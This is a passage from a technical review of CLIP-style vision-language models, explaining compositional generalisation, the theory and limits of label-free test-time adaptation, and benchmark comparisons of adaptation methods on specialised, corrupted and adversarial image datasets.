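Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that CLIP recognises an object more accurately when the image also contains something often mentioned with it in captions. They measured how strongly pairs of words were associated in LAION-400M captions using pointwise mutual information, which corrects for how common each word is. They then generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet object with a second object. CLIP's accuracy on the ImageNet object was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest pointwise mutual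 information than for the 5% with the lowest. Across four models, the difference shrank only from 14.8 points for the smallest to 13.4 for the largest.

The image generator may have drawn unusual pairs less well, but pasting small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs also produced a difference (10 points). Fine-tuning CLIP on such edited photographs reduced that difference to 1 point on new ones, but hardly changed the pattern on the generated images.

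The two studies used different tests. Wiedemer and colleagues counted a photograph of a dog, a frisbee, a bench and a bicycle as a new combination if no training example had all four, even if dogs and frisbees often appeared together. By this standard, 89–98% of the images used to search for captions were new combinations. Qu and Xie compared the most and least typical pairs, which is a stricter test of unfamiliar combinations. Part of the difference they found may also come from typical pairings providing useful clues, rather than from unusual ones causing confusion.

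Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount of data, the number of concepts and the share of combinations separately. They found that diversity improved performance on new combinations, while more data alone did not. With enough combinations, models learned vectors in which each concept contributes a separate part that is simply added. If the vector for a red cube is **red** + **cube**, for example, then

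$$\text{red cube}=\text{red ball}+\text{blue cube}-\text{blue ball}$$

and three combinations determine the fourth. Uselis and colleagues proved that vectors of this form allow perfect generalisation from a few combinations. CLIP and DINO performed above chance on new combinations but well short of perfectly, which suggests that their vectors have this structure only in part.

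## What can be proved about adaptation without labels

Most users cannot retrain CLIP on better data when it does badly on their images, but they can adapt it using the images they want to classify, even without labels. The theoretical question is when this adaptation lowers the error.

### How the methods work

In pseudo-labelling, the model classifies each unlabelled image and then trains on its own predictions as if they were true labels. It usually skips images where its confidence is below a threshold, and it may repeat the process with the updated model.

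Entropy minimisation trains the model to be more confident without choosing a label explicitly. The entropy of a prediction with class probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_C$ is

$$H(p)=-\sum_{k=1}^{C}p_k\log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Suppose CLIP gives a photograph the probabilities 0.6 for fox, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for badger, which have an entropy $H$ of 0.90. If a gradient step to reduce entropy could change the three scores freely, it would change each in proportion to $p_k(\log p_k+H)$, which is +0.23 for fox, −0.09 for dog and −0.14 for badger. This makes the prediction worse if the animal is a dog. *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bound Entropy Minimization* (2025) states that, in general, minimising entropy raises the probability of the most likely class and lowers the total for the rest.

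If adaptation could adjust each image's scores freely, the predicted class would never change, because the top score always gains most. Real methods change parameters that many images share, such as the scaling factors in the image encoder's normalisation layers. What the model learns from some images can therefore change its prediction for another.

Errors can spread in the same way. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, found that when CLIP misclassifies a corrupted image, the image is often almost as similar to the true class as to the predicted one. Entropy minimisation then lowers the true class's probability. Over a stream of images, a class the model slightly favours receives more pseudo-labels, and each update strengthens that bias until the model may assign almost all images to a few classes. Their method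 treats every class that scores close to the highest as a possible answer, and weakens updates towards classes the model has already predicted often.

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), a method from 2022, adapts the prompt to a single image. As Dong and colleagues describe, a tunable prompt consists of several adjustable vectors followed by the class name. TPT works as follows:

1. It makes many altered views of the image, mostly random crops.
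2. It classifies every view with the current prompt and keeps the views with the lowest entropy.
3. It averages the class probabilities of those views and adjusts the prompt vectors to lower the entropy of the average.
4. It classifies the original image with the adjusted prompt, then starts again from the original prompt for the next image.

Averaging before computing the entropy rewards agreement between views. If one view gives fox 0.9 and dog 0.1 and another gives the reverse, each has an entropy of 0.33, but their average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69. *Multi-Cache Enhanced Prototype Learning for Test-Time Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same loss to adjust the class vectors directly. It makes 32 views, including the original, and keeps the most confident tenth.

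Cache methods can avoid training altogether. For each class, they store the vectors of a few past test images that the model assigned to that class with low entropy. When a class's cache is full, a new image replaces the stored image with the highest entropy if its own is lower. To classify an image, the method adds a bonus to a class's score for each cached image of that class. With *z* the cosine similarity between the two images, the bonus is

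$$A(z)=\alpha\,e^{-\beta(1-z)}$$

With α = 1 and β = 5, a cached image with similarity 0.9 adds 0.61 and one with similarity 0.6 adds 0.14. Chen and colleagues use three caches: one for confident images, one for confident images that are also close to the centre of their class, and one for uncertain images, which count as evidence against some classes.

In *BoostAdapter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) also cache crops of the current image that the model classifies confidently, and use them only for that image's prediction. They argue that this does roughly what TPT does, because training a classifier on well-clustered images moves its class vectors towards the class centres, which a cache already represents. The argument is informal, and training need not stop at the centres, because on perfectly clustered images the loss keeps falling as the class vectors grow longer.

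### Two worlds with the same photographs

Suppose a user has 1,000 photographs of beetles from two species and adapts a model to them. Imagine two worlds that contain the same photographs, but in which every beetle's true label in one world is the opposite of its label in the other. Any method receives the same input in both worlds, so it gives the same answers (or, if it uses random numbers, the same answers with the same probabilities). Each answer is right in one world and wrong in the other, and therefore

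$$\text{error in world 1}+\text{error in world 2}=1$$

A method with an error of 8% in the first world has an error of 92% in the second, and any method has an error of at least 50% in one of the two. With *C* classes, rotating the labels gives *C* worlds, and each answer is right in exactly one of them. A method's accuracies across these worlds therefore add up to one, so its accuracy is at most 1/*C* in at least one world.

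The argument also rules out a guarantee that adaptation reduces error. If adapting the model lowers the error from 30% to 20% in the first world, it raises the error from 70% to 80% in the second.

Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Whether to Adapt*, use two such worlds to prove that, without assumptions about the data, no procedure that uses only unlabelled inputs can give an informative upper limit on how much the relation between inputs and labels has changed. A general guarantee for adaptation without labels is therefore impossible, and the useful question is which assumptions would make a guarantee possible.

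### The domain-adaptation bound and its hidden term

Labelled images from another source do not remove the problem, as the best-known bound in this field shows. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a source with labels, such as photographs, and a target without them, such as sketches. For every classifier *h* in a chosen class 𝓗 of two-class classifiers,

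$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d(S,T)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h'\in\mathcal H}\big[\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')\big]$$

Here $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the errors on the source and the target. The divergence *d* is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in 𝓗, between how often the pair disagrees on source images and how often it disagrees on target images. For example, if the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 6 percentage points and λ is 4%, the target error is at most 15%.

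The proof compares *h* with the classifier *h*\* that achieves the minimum in λ. The target error of *h* is at most the target error of *h*\* plus the rate at which the two disagree on target images. That rate exceeds the rate at which they disagree on source images by at most half the divergence. Their disagreement rate on source images is at most the sum of their source errors.

Labelled photographs are enough to estimate the source error. Unlabelled images are enough to estimate the divergence, because it depends on how often two classifiers disagree, not on which is right. But estimating the divergence takes a lot of data. For linear classifiers on 512-dimensional vectors, even with a million unlabelled images from each domain, the bound's allowance for sampling error alone is about 49 percentage points at 95% confidence.

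The term λ depends on the target labels, so it can't be estimated from unlabelled data alone. For example, suppose the target images have the same distribution as the source images. If their labels also follow the source's rule, and some classifier in 𝓗 fits that rule, then λ is 0. If every target label is reversed instead, any classifier's source and target errors add up to 1, so λ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

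A common way to avoid λ is to assume covariate shift, meaning that the frequency of images differs between source and target but each image's label does not. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) showed that this is not enough, even if the divergence is small. In the paper's example, source points labelled 0 alternate along a line with target points labelled 1. No point occurs in both sets, so covariate shift holds automatically. Any threshold splits the two sets in almost the same proportions, so the divergence is small. Each set also has a threshold that classifies it perfectly, but the best threshold for the source gets nearly every target point wrong. Collections of photographs also rarely share exactly the same image, so covariate shift can hold for them almost automatically too.

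Assuming that exact inputs do recur helps only with enormous samples. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives a theorem by Ben-David and Urner for the case where the divergence is zero, some classifier in 𝓗 is perfect on the target, and source examples cover the target's inputs reasonably well. Reaching an error of ε with probability 1 − δ can still require at least

$$\sqrt{(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta))\,|X|}$$

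examples from the two sources together, where |*X*| is the number of possible inputs. For black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 9 × 10¹⁴ examples.

### What the text vectors add

Unlike the methods in these theorems, CLIP was trained on many captions that link the word "fox" to pictures of foxes, so a labelling in which every fox is a "dog" is not a serious possibility. Its text vectors also give each group of images a name, which clustering alone cannot do.

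Formally, however, the two-worlds argument still applies. The captions were written before the task existed and are the same in both worlds, so CLIP and any method that adapts it still give the same answers in both. Excluding the second world requires assuming that the task uses words the way web captions do and that captions contain enough information to determine the labels. Mehta and Harchaoui's prompt bias and residual dependence measure how far this assumption fails, but calculating either one requires labels.

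The two worlds need to differ only in the labels that the captions leave ambiguous. Suppose captions determine the label for 80% of a user's photographs, but the other 20% are captioned only "a crane", which could mean the bird or the machine. Two worlds can agree on the 80% and have opposite labels for the rest, so any method has an error of at least 10% in one of them. Text vectors therefore reduce the worst-case error by an amount that depends on the task.

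### A change in class frequencies

A guarantee becomes possible if only the class frequencies change, so that foxes still look like foxes and dogs like dogs. Suppose a user has labelled photographs from an old wildlife camera, and CLIP predicts "fox" for 90% of the foxes and 20% of the dogs. At a new camera, it predicts "fox" for 34% of the unlabelled photographs. If π is the share of foxes there, then

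$$0.9\,\pi+0.2\,(1-\pi)=0.34$$

so π is 0.2. The error at the new camera is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 18%, which the user has found without any new labels. With more classes, there is one such equation per class, and the frequencies have a unique solution if the matrix of prediction rates is invertible. In the example, if the rates of 90% and 20% are exact, 10,000 unlabelled photographs determine π to within about two percentage points with 95% confidence.

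Under the same assumption, the user can adapt the model by reweighting its probabilities. If foxes and dogs were equally common at the old camera, the user multiplies CLIP's probability for fox by 0.2/0.5 and its probability for dog by 0.8/0.5, then rescales them to add up to one. A fox probability of 0.70 becomes 0.37. By Bayes' rule, if the original probabilities were correct at the old camera, the new ones are correct at the new camera, and no classifier can have a lower error there.

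Unlabelled images can sometimes refute the assumption. If CLIP predicted "fox" for only 10% of the new photographs, no value of π between 0 and 1 would fit. But a prediction rate of 34% could also mean that the new camera takes blurry night pictures in which foxes look like dogs.

### Well-separated clusters

Pseudo-labelling works if the classes form separate clusters and the model is mostly right in each. Suppose a chain of images from the same class connects any two images of that class, with each image less than some distance *r* from the next, and images of different classes are always more than *r* apart. Linking all images closer than *r* then recovers the classes exactly, though not their names. If the model labels more than half of every cluster correctly, giving each cluster its most common pseudo-label removes every error.

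On 100 foxes and 100 dogs, a model that initially gets 60 foxes and 80 dogs right improves from 70% to 100% accuracy. But a model that initially gets 45 foxes and 80 dogs right drops from 62.5% to 50%, because every fox ends up labelled "dog". Perfect separation guarantees that all images in a cluster end up with the same label, but whether that label is correct depends on the model's initial accuracy within the cluster.

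*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes theorems about more realistic training on overlapping clusters. When the features of two classes follow bell-shaped distributions, gradient descent can approach the best classifier using soft pseudo-labels derived from the original training loss, but it can fail with hard pseudo-labels, which treat the top class as certain. Other work relates long-term collapse to the error rate of the pseudo-labels, the structure of the classes and the size of the updates.

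If the images change gradually, for example from noon to dusk to night, the model can adapt to each stage before moving on to the next. The survey cites a bound on the final error of this procedure, which holds if consecutive stages are similar and their order is known. An ordinary stream of test images may not meet either condition.

### Connections between photographs and sketches

A model can also recognise classes in a new style when each class doesn't form one tight cluster across styles. *Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) studies models trained contrastively on unlabelled images in two styles, then fine-tuned on labelled images in one. Shen and colleagues found that contrastive features differ substantially between the styles, whereas under older theories, features should look the same in both. They proved that contrastive features can still generalise because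 they separate information about style from information about class.

A small calculation with the spectral loss shows how this can happen. Take four equally common groups: dog photos, cat photos, dog sketches and cat sketches. Let *s* measure how often two images from the same group form a true pair in contrastive training. Let *a* be the corresponding number for two groups with the same class but different styles, *b* for the same style but different classes, and *c* for groups that differ in both. The best vectors for the spectral loss use the strongest patterns in this table of connections. Apart from a constant, there are three possible patterns:

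| Pattern | Groups on one side | Strength | Example with *a* = 2 | Example with *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Dog photos, cat photos | *s* + *b* − *a* − *c* | 11 | 12.5 |
| Class | Dog photos, dog sketches | *s* + *a* − *b* − *c* | 7 | 5.5 |
| Mixed | Dog photos, cat sketches | *s* + *c* − *a* − *b* | 5 | 6.5 |

Both examples use *s* = 10, *b* = 4 and *c* = 1. With three dimensions, the vectors keep the constant and the two strongest patterns. When *a* is 2, those patterns are style and class. The style coordinate is the same for all photographs, so a classifier trained on labelled photographs relies on the class coordinate and labels every sketch correctly. When *a* is 0.5, the mixed pattern replaces the class pattern. It separates dogs from cats in photographs equally well but has the opposite sign for sketches, so the classifier gets every sketch wrong.

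Success in this example requires *a* and *b* to be larger than *c*. Dog photos may be linked more strongly to cat photos than to dog sketches, as in the first example. For CLIP, the links can come from captions that photos and sketches share. But to check whether *a* exceeds *c* for a new collection of sketches, a user would have to know which sketches show dogs.

### When the adaptation loss points the right way

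Another kind of assumption concerns the loss that the method minimises. Let ψ be the adaptation loss, such as entropy, and ℓ the loss one would calculate with the true labels. A small gradient step of size η on ψ changes ℓ by approximately

$$-\eta\,\langle\nabla\psi,\nabla\ell\rangle$$

so the step helps if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. In the photograph with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they do if the animal is a fox and do not if it is a dog. Over a whole batch, entropy minimisation helps only if its effect on the correctly classified images outweighs its effect on the others.

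Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, build a theorem for streams on this idea. They assume that, for parameters near the original ones,

$$\langle\nabla\psi,\nabla\ell\rangle\;\ge\;\alpha\,\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2-\zeta$$

where α measures how well the gradients agree and ζ allows for some misalignment. After a sudden change in the images, the number of batches of size *B* that a simple gradient method needs to come within ε of its target loss is then at most of order

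$$\frac{C_\phi}{B\,\alpha^2\,\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{\Delta+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

where Δ limits the size of the change. Halving α quadruples this number. They also proved that no method that receives only noisy gradients of ψ can do much better in the worst case. If ζ is too large compared with ε, the upper bound gives no guarantee, however long the stream.

The factor $C_\phi$ measures how much consecutive images resemble one another. It is 1 for independent images and rises quickly as the dependence gets stronger. If the dependence between batches falls by 75% with each step, $C_\phi$ is 5, and in the theorem a batch of 64 images counts as about 13 independent ones. If it falls by only 19% per step, $C_\phi$ is 37 and the batch counts as fewer than two.

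"Recovery" in this theorem is relative to the true loss of the parameters that minimise ψ, which may be higher than the model's loss before adaptation. The theorem also assumes that ψ is strongly convex (bowl-shaped) near the original parameters. The entropy of a single two-class prediction does not meet this assumption, because it forms a hill when plotted against the difference between the two scores.

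Zhou and colleagues measured the alignment for Tent, a standard entropy-minimisation method, on three collections of corrupted images. It was positive on all three, and Tent improved accuracy. When consecutive images were strongly related, the alignment became negative and Tent collapsed. This supports alignment as an explanation of when Tent works, but calculating it requires the true labels, so a user without them cannot check it beforehand.

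### Bounds for CLIP with a cache

Zhang and colleagues offer an error bound for CLIP with a cache, adapting a proof for an earlier memory-based method called AdaNPC. It treats the cache as a nearest-neighbour classifier. If the method stores *k* of *n* confident past images, the error above the lowest possible is at most of order

$$\left[\Big(\frac1k\Big)^{1/4}+\Big(\frac{k}{c\,n}\Big)^{1/d}\right]^{1+\beta}$$

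The first term reflects noise in the cached labels and shrinks as the method stores more images. The second reflects the distance from a test image to its cached neighbours. *c* describes how densely past images surround each test image, *d* is the number of dimensions, and β (unrelated to the β in the cache formula) is larger when fewer images are near the boundary between classes.

In 512 dimensions, the second term hardly shrinks as the number of past images grows. With *k* = 10, a million past images and *c* = 1, it is 0.98, and halving it would take 2⁵¹² times as many images. With β and all constants also set to 1, the bound is about 2.4, which is vacuous. The bound could be useful if CLIP's image vectors varied in only a few dimensions, but the theorem does not establish this.

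The assumptions about density are also inconsistent. The theorem requires the images to have a density in *d*-dimensional space, but CLIP's vectors have length one, so they lie on a sphere, which has no volume in that space. A later step of the proof assumes a finite number of possible images, and these have no density either.

The proof's most important assumption is that the cached pseudo-labels equal the true class probabilities on average. Zhang and colleagues call this natural because the cache stores only confident predictions. But in the second beetle world, the same predictions are just as confident and nearly all wrong. The proof therefore assumes most of what a guarantee would have to prove. Adding crops does not fix this, because crops of one image may all show the same misleading background.

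Chen and colleagues extend this bound to their cache of images close to a class centre and conclude that the extra cache makes the bound strictly smaller. They assume that an image's having low entropy is independent of its being close to the centre, which is unlikely because CLIP tends to be more confident about typical images. The density condition also fails for test images far from the centre, because none of these cached images are near them. Even if every step held, a smaller upper bound would not prove that the error itself is smaller.

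| Condition | Can a user check it without labels? |
|---|---|
| Test images come independently from one source | Partly; repeated scenes or gradual changes are evidence against it |
| Many past images surround each test image | Distances are easy to measure, but not a density in hundreds of dimensions |
| Few images are near the true boundary between classes | No |
| Cached labels are right on average | No |
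| Confidence is independent of distance from the class centre | Yes, by comparing the two |

A user who could label a random sample of images to check the cached labels could instead use such a sample to bound the classifier's error directly. With 200 random labelled test images and a classifier fixed beforehand, the simple bound for a finished model limits the error to about 8.7 percentage points above the measured value, at 95% confidence. This bound needs no assumption about density or caches.

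### Certifying the decision to adapt

Ariq and colleagues ask a narrower question: is the adapted model better than the original? They bound the difference *D* between the error of the adapted model and that of the original. For a source with labels and a target without them,

$$D_T\;\le\;D_S+B\cdot\text{MMD}(S,T)+2a+\nu$$

MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures the distance between the two sets of inputs and can be estimated without labels. The constants *B* and *a* describe how smoothly the difference in error varies with the input, and ν is the effect of any change in how labels depend on inputs. As with λ, the user cannot estimate ν from unlabelled data, so has to assume a value or check some labels. If the upper limit on $D_T$ is below zero, the user adopts the adapted model, and otherwise keeps the original.

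MMD does not measure the direction of a change, so the bound penalises the adapted model even when the inputs shift towards ones on which it is better. A second version of the bound accounts for direction. In a simulation, adaptation raised the error by 57.6 percentage points on the source but lowered it by the same amount on the target. Over 1,000 repetitions, the second version always accepted the adapted model and the first never did.

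On real data about forest types, the certificate rejected every update. Applying the updates anyway would have raised the error by up to 2.75 percentage points in the main tests, though some would have brought small improvements. A trial with Tent on corrupted images did not satisfy the theorem's conditions, and one term of the bound alone averaged 45.9 percentage points. Ariq and colleagues describe useful certificates for unrestricted neural networks as an open problem.

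A weaker guarantee needs no assumptions about labels. Adaptation can change the error only on images whose predicted class has changed. If the adapted model predicts a different class for 3% of the images, its error differs from the original model's by at most three percentage points. To find out whether the error rose or fell, a user needs to label only images on which the original and adapted models disagree. In one of Ariq and colleagues' simulations, the models disagreed on about 1% of inputs. Concentrating 2,000 labels on those inputs reduced the uncertainty from 0.581 to 0.032, but finding them required screening about 200,000 unlabelled inputs.

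### Alarms that detect a shift

A system can also test for shift as images arrive. The September 2026 survey describes Protected TTA, which detects changes in prediction entropy by betting. In a simplified version, the test starts with one unit of money and bets on each new prediction. It multiplies the money by 1.5 if the prediction's entropy is above the median for the original images and by 0.5 if it is below. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair, and the probability that the money reaches 100 units is at most 1%, no matter how long the test runs. If 80% of predictions have above-median entropy after a shift, the money typically reaches 100 units after about 25 images.

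*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) instead proposes a monitor for the error of the model as it changes. The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error so far exceeds an upper bound on the original error. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, provided only that the loss is bounded. This version needs labels for the test batches. Without labels, the monitor must replace the error with a substitute such as confidence, and the guarantee then depends on how informative the substitute is.

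Controlling false alarms does not limit how often a test misses a real problem. A change in lighting can raise entropy while the predictions stay correct, and a model that starts predicting a single class for every input can become more confident. In the beetle example, the entropies are the same in both worlds, so the betting test behaves the same way whether the error is 8% or 92%.

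## What tests of adaptation without labels have found

Because no theorem can guarantee that adaptation will lower the error on a new task, researchers test the methods on benchmark datasets. Each method adapts a model without using the labels, and researchers then use them to score the model's predictions.

### Fifteen methods under common conditions

Early results were hard to compare because developers often copied a rival method's accuracy from another paper, even if that paper had used a different version of CLIP, other prompts or another test procedure. In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran 15 test-time methods on 15 datasets, using the same models and prompt for every method. Eight of the methods are episodic, which means they treat every image separately, and seven are online, which means they carry information from one image to the next. The episodic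 methods all received the same 64 views of each image.

The table gives some of the results for CLIP ResNet-50, a convolutional version of the model. The specialised datasets cover subjects such as pets, cars, textures and satellite images.

| Method | What it does | Accuracy, ten specialised datasets | Accuracy, ImageNet and four variants | Calibration error, ten specialised datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
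| CLIP | No adaptation | 55.8% | 44.2% | 5.7 |
| TPT (episodic) | Tunes the prompt for each image | 57.8% | 47.2% | 11.3 |
| ZERO (episodic) | Takes a vote among the most confident views, without training | 55.8% | 47.5% | – |
| BoostAdapter (online) | Caches past images and crops of the current one | 58.6% | 48.1% | 17.3 |
| ECALP (online) | Spreads labels through a graph of similar images and prompts | 59.4% | 46.1% | 32.2 |

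On the specialised datasets, TPT, a method from 2022, beat all six later episodic methods tested on this model. On ImageNet and its variants, the best later episodic method beat TPT by only 0.3 percentage points. The "illusion" in the title therefore refers mostly to progress since TPT, because several methods did improve on unadapted CLIP. ECALP did so most consistently. Sheng and colleagues also applied it to three fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and it raised accuracy in 39 of the 40 combinations of model and specialised dataset.

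Gains on CLIP did not always carry over to other models. With SigLIP, TPT was the only episodic method that improved accuracy on the specialised datasets, from 73.9% to 74.1%. But on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected to be difficult, ZERO raised SigLIP's accuracy from 45.1% to 61.8%.

### More accurate but less trustworthy

The last column of the table measures how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy. The researchers sort the predictions into 20 groups by confidence and calculate

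$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_{b=1}^{20}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ of the *n* predictions fall in group *b*. If a model is 90% confident in a group of predictions and gets 60% of them right, that group's difference is 30 percentage points.

Every method whose calibration error was measured had a higher error than unadapted CLIP, and ECALP had the highest. On ImageNet-A, ECALP's accuracy was 22.3% and its calibration error was 75.8 percentage points. If ECALP is overconfident in every confidence bin, its average confidence is about 98%. A user who relied on these confidences to decide which predictions to check would check almost none, although more than three quarters are wrong.

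Episodic adaptation also made it harder to recognise images that belong to none of the listed classes. With half the class names removed, CLIP gave an image from a listed class a higher confidence than one from a removed class 66.2% of the time. Episodic adaptation lowered this to between 62.1% and 65.6%.

Adversarial images are images that an attacker has altered imperceptibly to cause errors. CLIP ViT-B/16, a transformer version, classified 1.8% of them correctly, TPT 1.9% and ZERO 37.7%. However, the researchers designed the alterations to fool unadapted CLIP, so an attacker who targeted ZERO itself might reduce its accuracy further.

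### What produces the gains

In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 methods, mostly on CLIP ViT-B/16, and varied their components separately, including the amount of training per image. On ImageNet-A, increasing TPT from one update step to 20 raised accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% but took 15 times as long. TPS, which shifts the class vectors instead of tuning the prompt, gained less than 0.8 points from extra steps.

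Using more views helped TPT about as much as extra training, and helped TPS far more than extra training did. With a single update step, using more views added 3.8 points for TPT and 7.5 for TPS. Keeping only the most confident views, rather than all of them, added about 3.0 points for TPT and 7.8 for TPS.

Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, separated the stages further. On ImageNet-A, choosing the confident views raised accuracy by 18.9 percentage points, the method of combining them added 2.1 points, and the training step lowered accuracy by 0.03 points.

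These results seem to conflict on whether training matters because the two studies compute the final prediction differently. TPT's prediction comes from the original image, so the views can affect it only through training. Sukumar and Thayasiyam averaged the predictions for the selected views, which leaves little for training to add. ZERO also skips training, and it scored 56.1% on ImageNet-A in Huang, Chen and colleagues' main comparison, against 52.1% for TPT.

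Prompts account for some of the apparent gains. In Huang, Chen and colleagues' study, the best method on the ten specialised datasets was OnZeta, which estimates how common each class is from the stream of images. It raised accuracy from 63.8% to 69.4%, but it used seven prompt templates and averaged its predictions over five orderings of the images, while unadapted CLIP used one template. With ResNet-50, OnZeta gained 4.7 points in that study but only 1.7 in Sheng and colleagues' study, where every method used the same single prompt.

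### Why confidence cannot find the right view

Random crops sometimes miss the object. A crop covering 8% of a photograph may contain only background and still lead to a confident prediction. A method that selects views for low entropy then keeps this crop and may discard one that contains the object but gives a less confident prediction.

Sukumar and Thayasiyam tested how well entropy separates correct views of an image from incorrect ones. Over all images, a correct view had lower entropy than an incorrect one 78.8% of the time. This fell to 50.3%, no better than chance, on images where the averaged prediction was wrong but at least one view was right. Such images made up 49–73% of all errors, and a better choice of views could have corrected them.

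That figure is low partly because the test uses images on which the confident views have already failed. The experiment therefore used half of each image's views to find the errors and the other half to test the ranking. This split removes coincidences between individual views, but a background that looks like another class will still cause errors in both halves.

Choosing views by lowest entropy was still slightly better than choosing them at random. On the rescuable images, accuracy was 20.2% with the lowest-entropy views, 17.2% with random views and 84.0% when the true label guided the choice. A real method should not be expected to reach 84.0%, because some of the many views may be right by luck.

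Entropy looks more useful in Huang, Chen and colleagues' data, where a batch's entropy correlated at −0.93 with its accuracy. The two findings are compatible because entropy can distinguish easy batches from hard ones without identifying which crop of a hard image gives a prediction to trust. Entropy also does not depend on which class a prediction favours.

### When mistakes accumulate

An episodic method discards the effect of a confident mistake before the next image, but an online method may build on it. Huang, Chen and colleagues showed this by varying how often TPT resets to its original prompt. With no resets, it did well on the first block of 500 images, but accuracy fell below 10% within four blocks and ended near 3%.

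DPE, which adjusts text and image vectors for each class over the stream, failed in a similar way when Sheng and colleagues applied it to TeCoA, a version of CLIP trained to resist adversarial images. Average accuracy on the specialised datasets fell from 36.2% to 18.2%. It fell from 76.0% to 2.8% on 37 breeds of pets, from 22.4% to 0.4% on 196 types of car, and from 38.3% to 0.9% on 101 human actions. The lower figure in each of these three cases is roughly the accuracy one would get by giving every image the same label.

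Caches can accumulate errors too, even though they don't change the model's parameters. *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of correctly labelled images in the caches of existing methods declined as testing went on. This contradicts the main assumption of the error bound for CLIP with a cache, which is that cached labels are right on average.

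Adversarial images in a stream can also affect predictions for unaltered ones. Sheng and colleagues mixed the two and measured accuracy on the unaltered images. On satellite photographs, the accuracy of one version of the cache method DMN dropped from 35.8% to 14.8%, below the 23.1% of unadapted CLIP. Averaged over ten datasets, the losses were at most 1.9 percentage points. The researchers suspect that some methods stored the adversarial images as examples.

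### Corrupted images

Some of the largest gains are on images with artificial noise, blur or similar damage. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested 15 types of damage at the highest severity, and the table shows CLIP ViT-B/16's results on four of them. BATCLIP adapts the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the encoders.

| Damage | CLIP | TPT | DPE | ZERO | BATCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
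| Gaussian noise | 13.3% | 8.9% | 6.8% | 3.8% | 19.4% |
| Elastic distortion | 13.4% | 14.3% | 18.7% | 15.0% | 27.5% |
| Low contrast | 17.1% | 19.4% | 22.8% | 23.5% | 25.6% |
| Pixelation | 33.0% | 35.4% | 39.7% | 35.3% | 37.8% |
| *Average of all 15* | *25.5%* | *25.6%* | *27.7%* | *23.0%* | *30.9%* |

BATCLIP improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 types and left the other unchanged. DeYO, which also adapts normalisation layers but selects its training images more carefully, averaged 35.0%. Huang, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the kind of damage, since noise and blur change the statistics of signals inside the encoder and normalisation layers can correct for that. On ImageNet variants without such damage, DeYO improved accuracy only from 57.2% to 57.9%.

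The method by Huang, Wang and colleagues, which treats all high-scoring classes as possible answers, did slightly better in its developers' own tests. It scored 36.1% on the same kind of damaged images, 11.6 points above CLIP, and ranked first on all 15 types of damage.

The benefit also depends on the encoder. With ResNet-50, BATCLIP lowered accuracy on damaged images from 11.3% to 3.2%, and on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 58.2% to 36.4%.

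TPT and DPE lowered accuracy on all three types of noise and raised it on the other 12 types of corruption. One theorem on test-time adaptation guarantees progress if the gradient of the adaptation loss broadly agrees with the gradient of the true loss. Such agreement is less likely when most predictions are wrong. The results for noise fit this account, but low starting accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because CLIP is about equally inaccurate on elastic distortion, where both methods raised accuracy.

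The satellite photographs are another case in which adaptation can help although a theorem's conditions fail. Pseudo-labelling provably corrects every error if the classes form separate clusters and the model is right on more than half of each. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, CLIP ResNet-50 classified only 23.7% of the satellite photographs correctly. If the ten classes are about equally common, it must be wrong on most images in at least half of them. ECALP still raised accuracy to 30.2%. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so methods can succeed without them, though success is then not guaranteed.

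### Too few classes, or too few names

Benchmarks usually contain all the listed classes in a well-mixed order. In practice, a satellite image cut into patches may contain only three of the ten kinds of land on the user's list, and consecutive video frames tend to show the same thing. In *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues (2025) varied the number of classes in each batch and the similarity of consecutive images. They found that under these conditions, existing methods often made CLIP less accurate than it was without adaptation. Some methods are designed for equally common classes, and others for batches with only a few classes.

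Their own method, StatA, keeps class vectors close to the text when there is little evidence. If the total probability of class *k* over the images in a batch is *n*, its new centre is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,(\text{average image vector})+\frac{1}{n+1}\,(\text{text vector})$$

where the average gives more weight to images that are more likely to belong to the class. A class with no images keeps its text vector, while one with nine images gets 90% of its centre from them.

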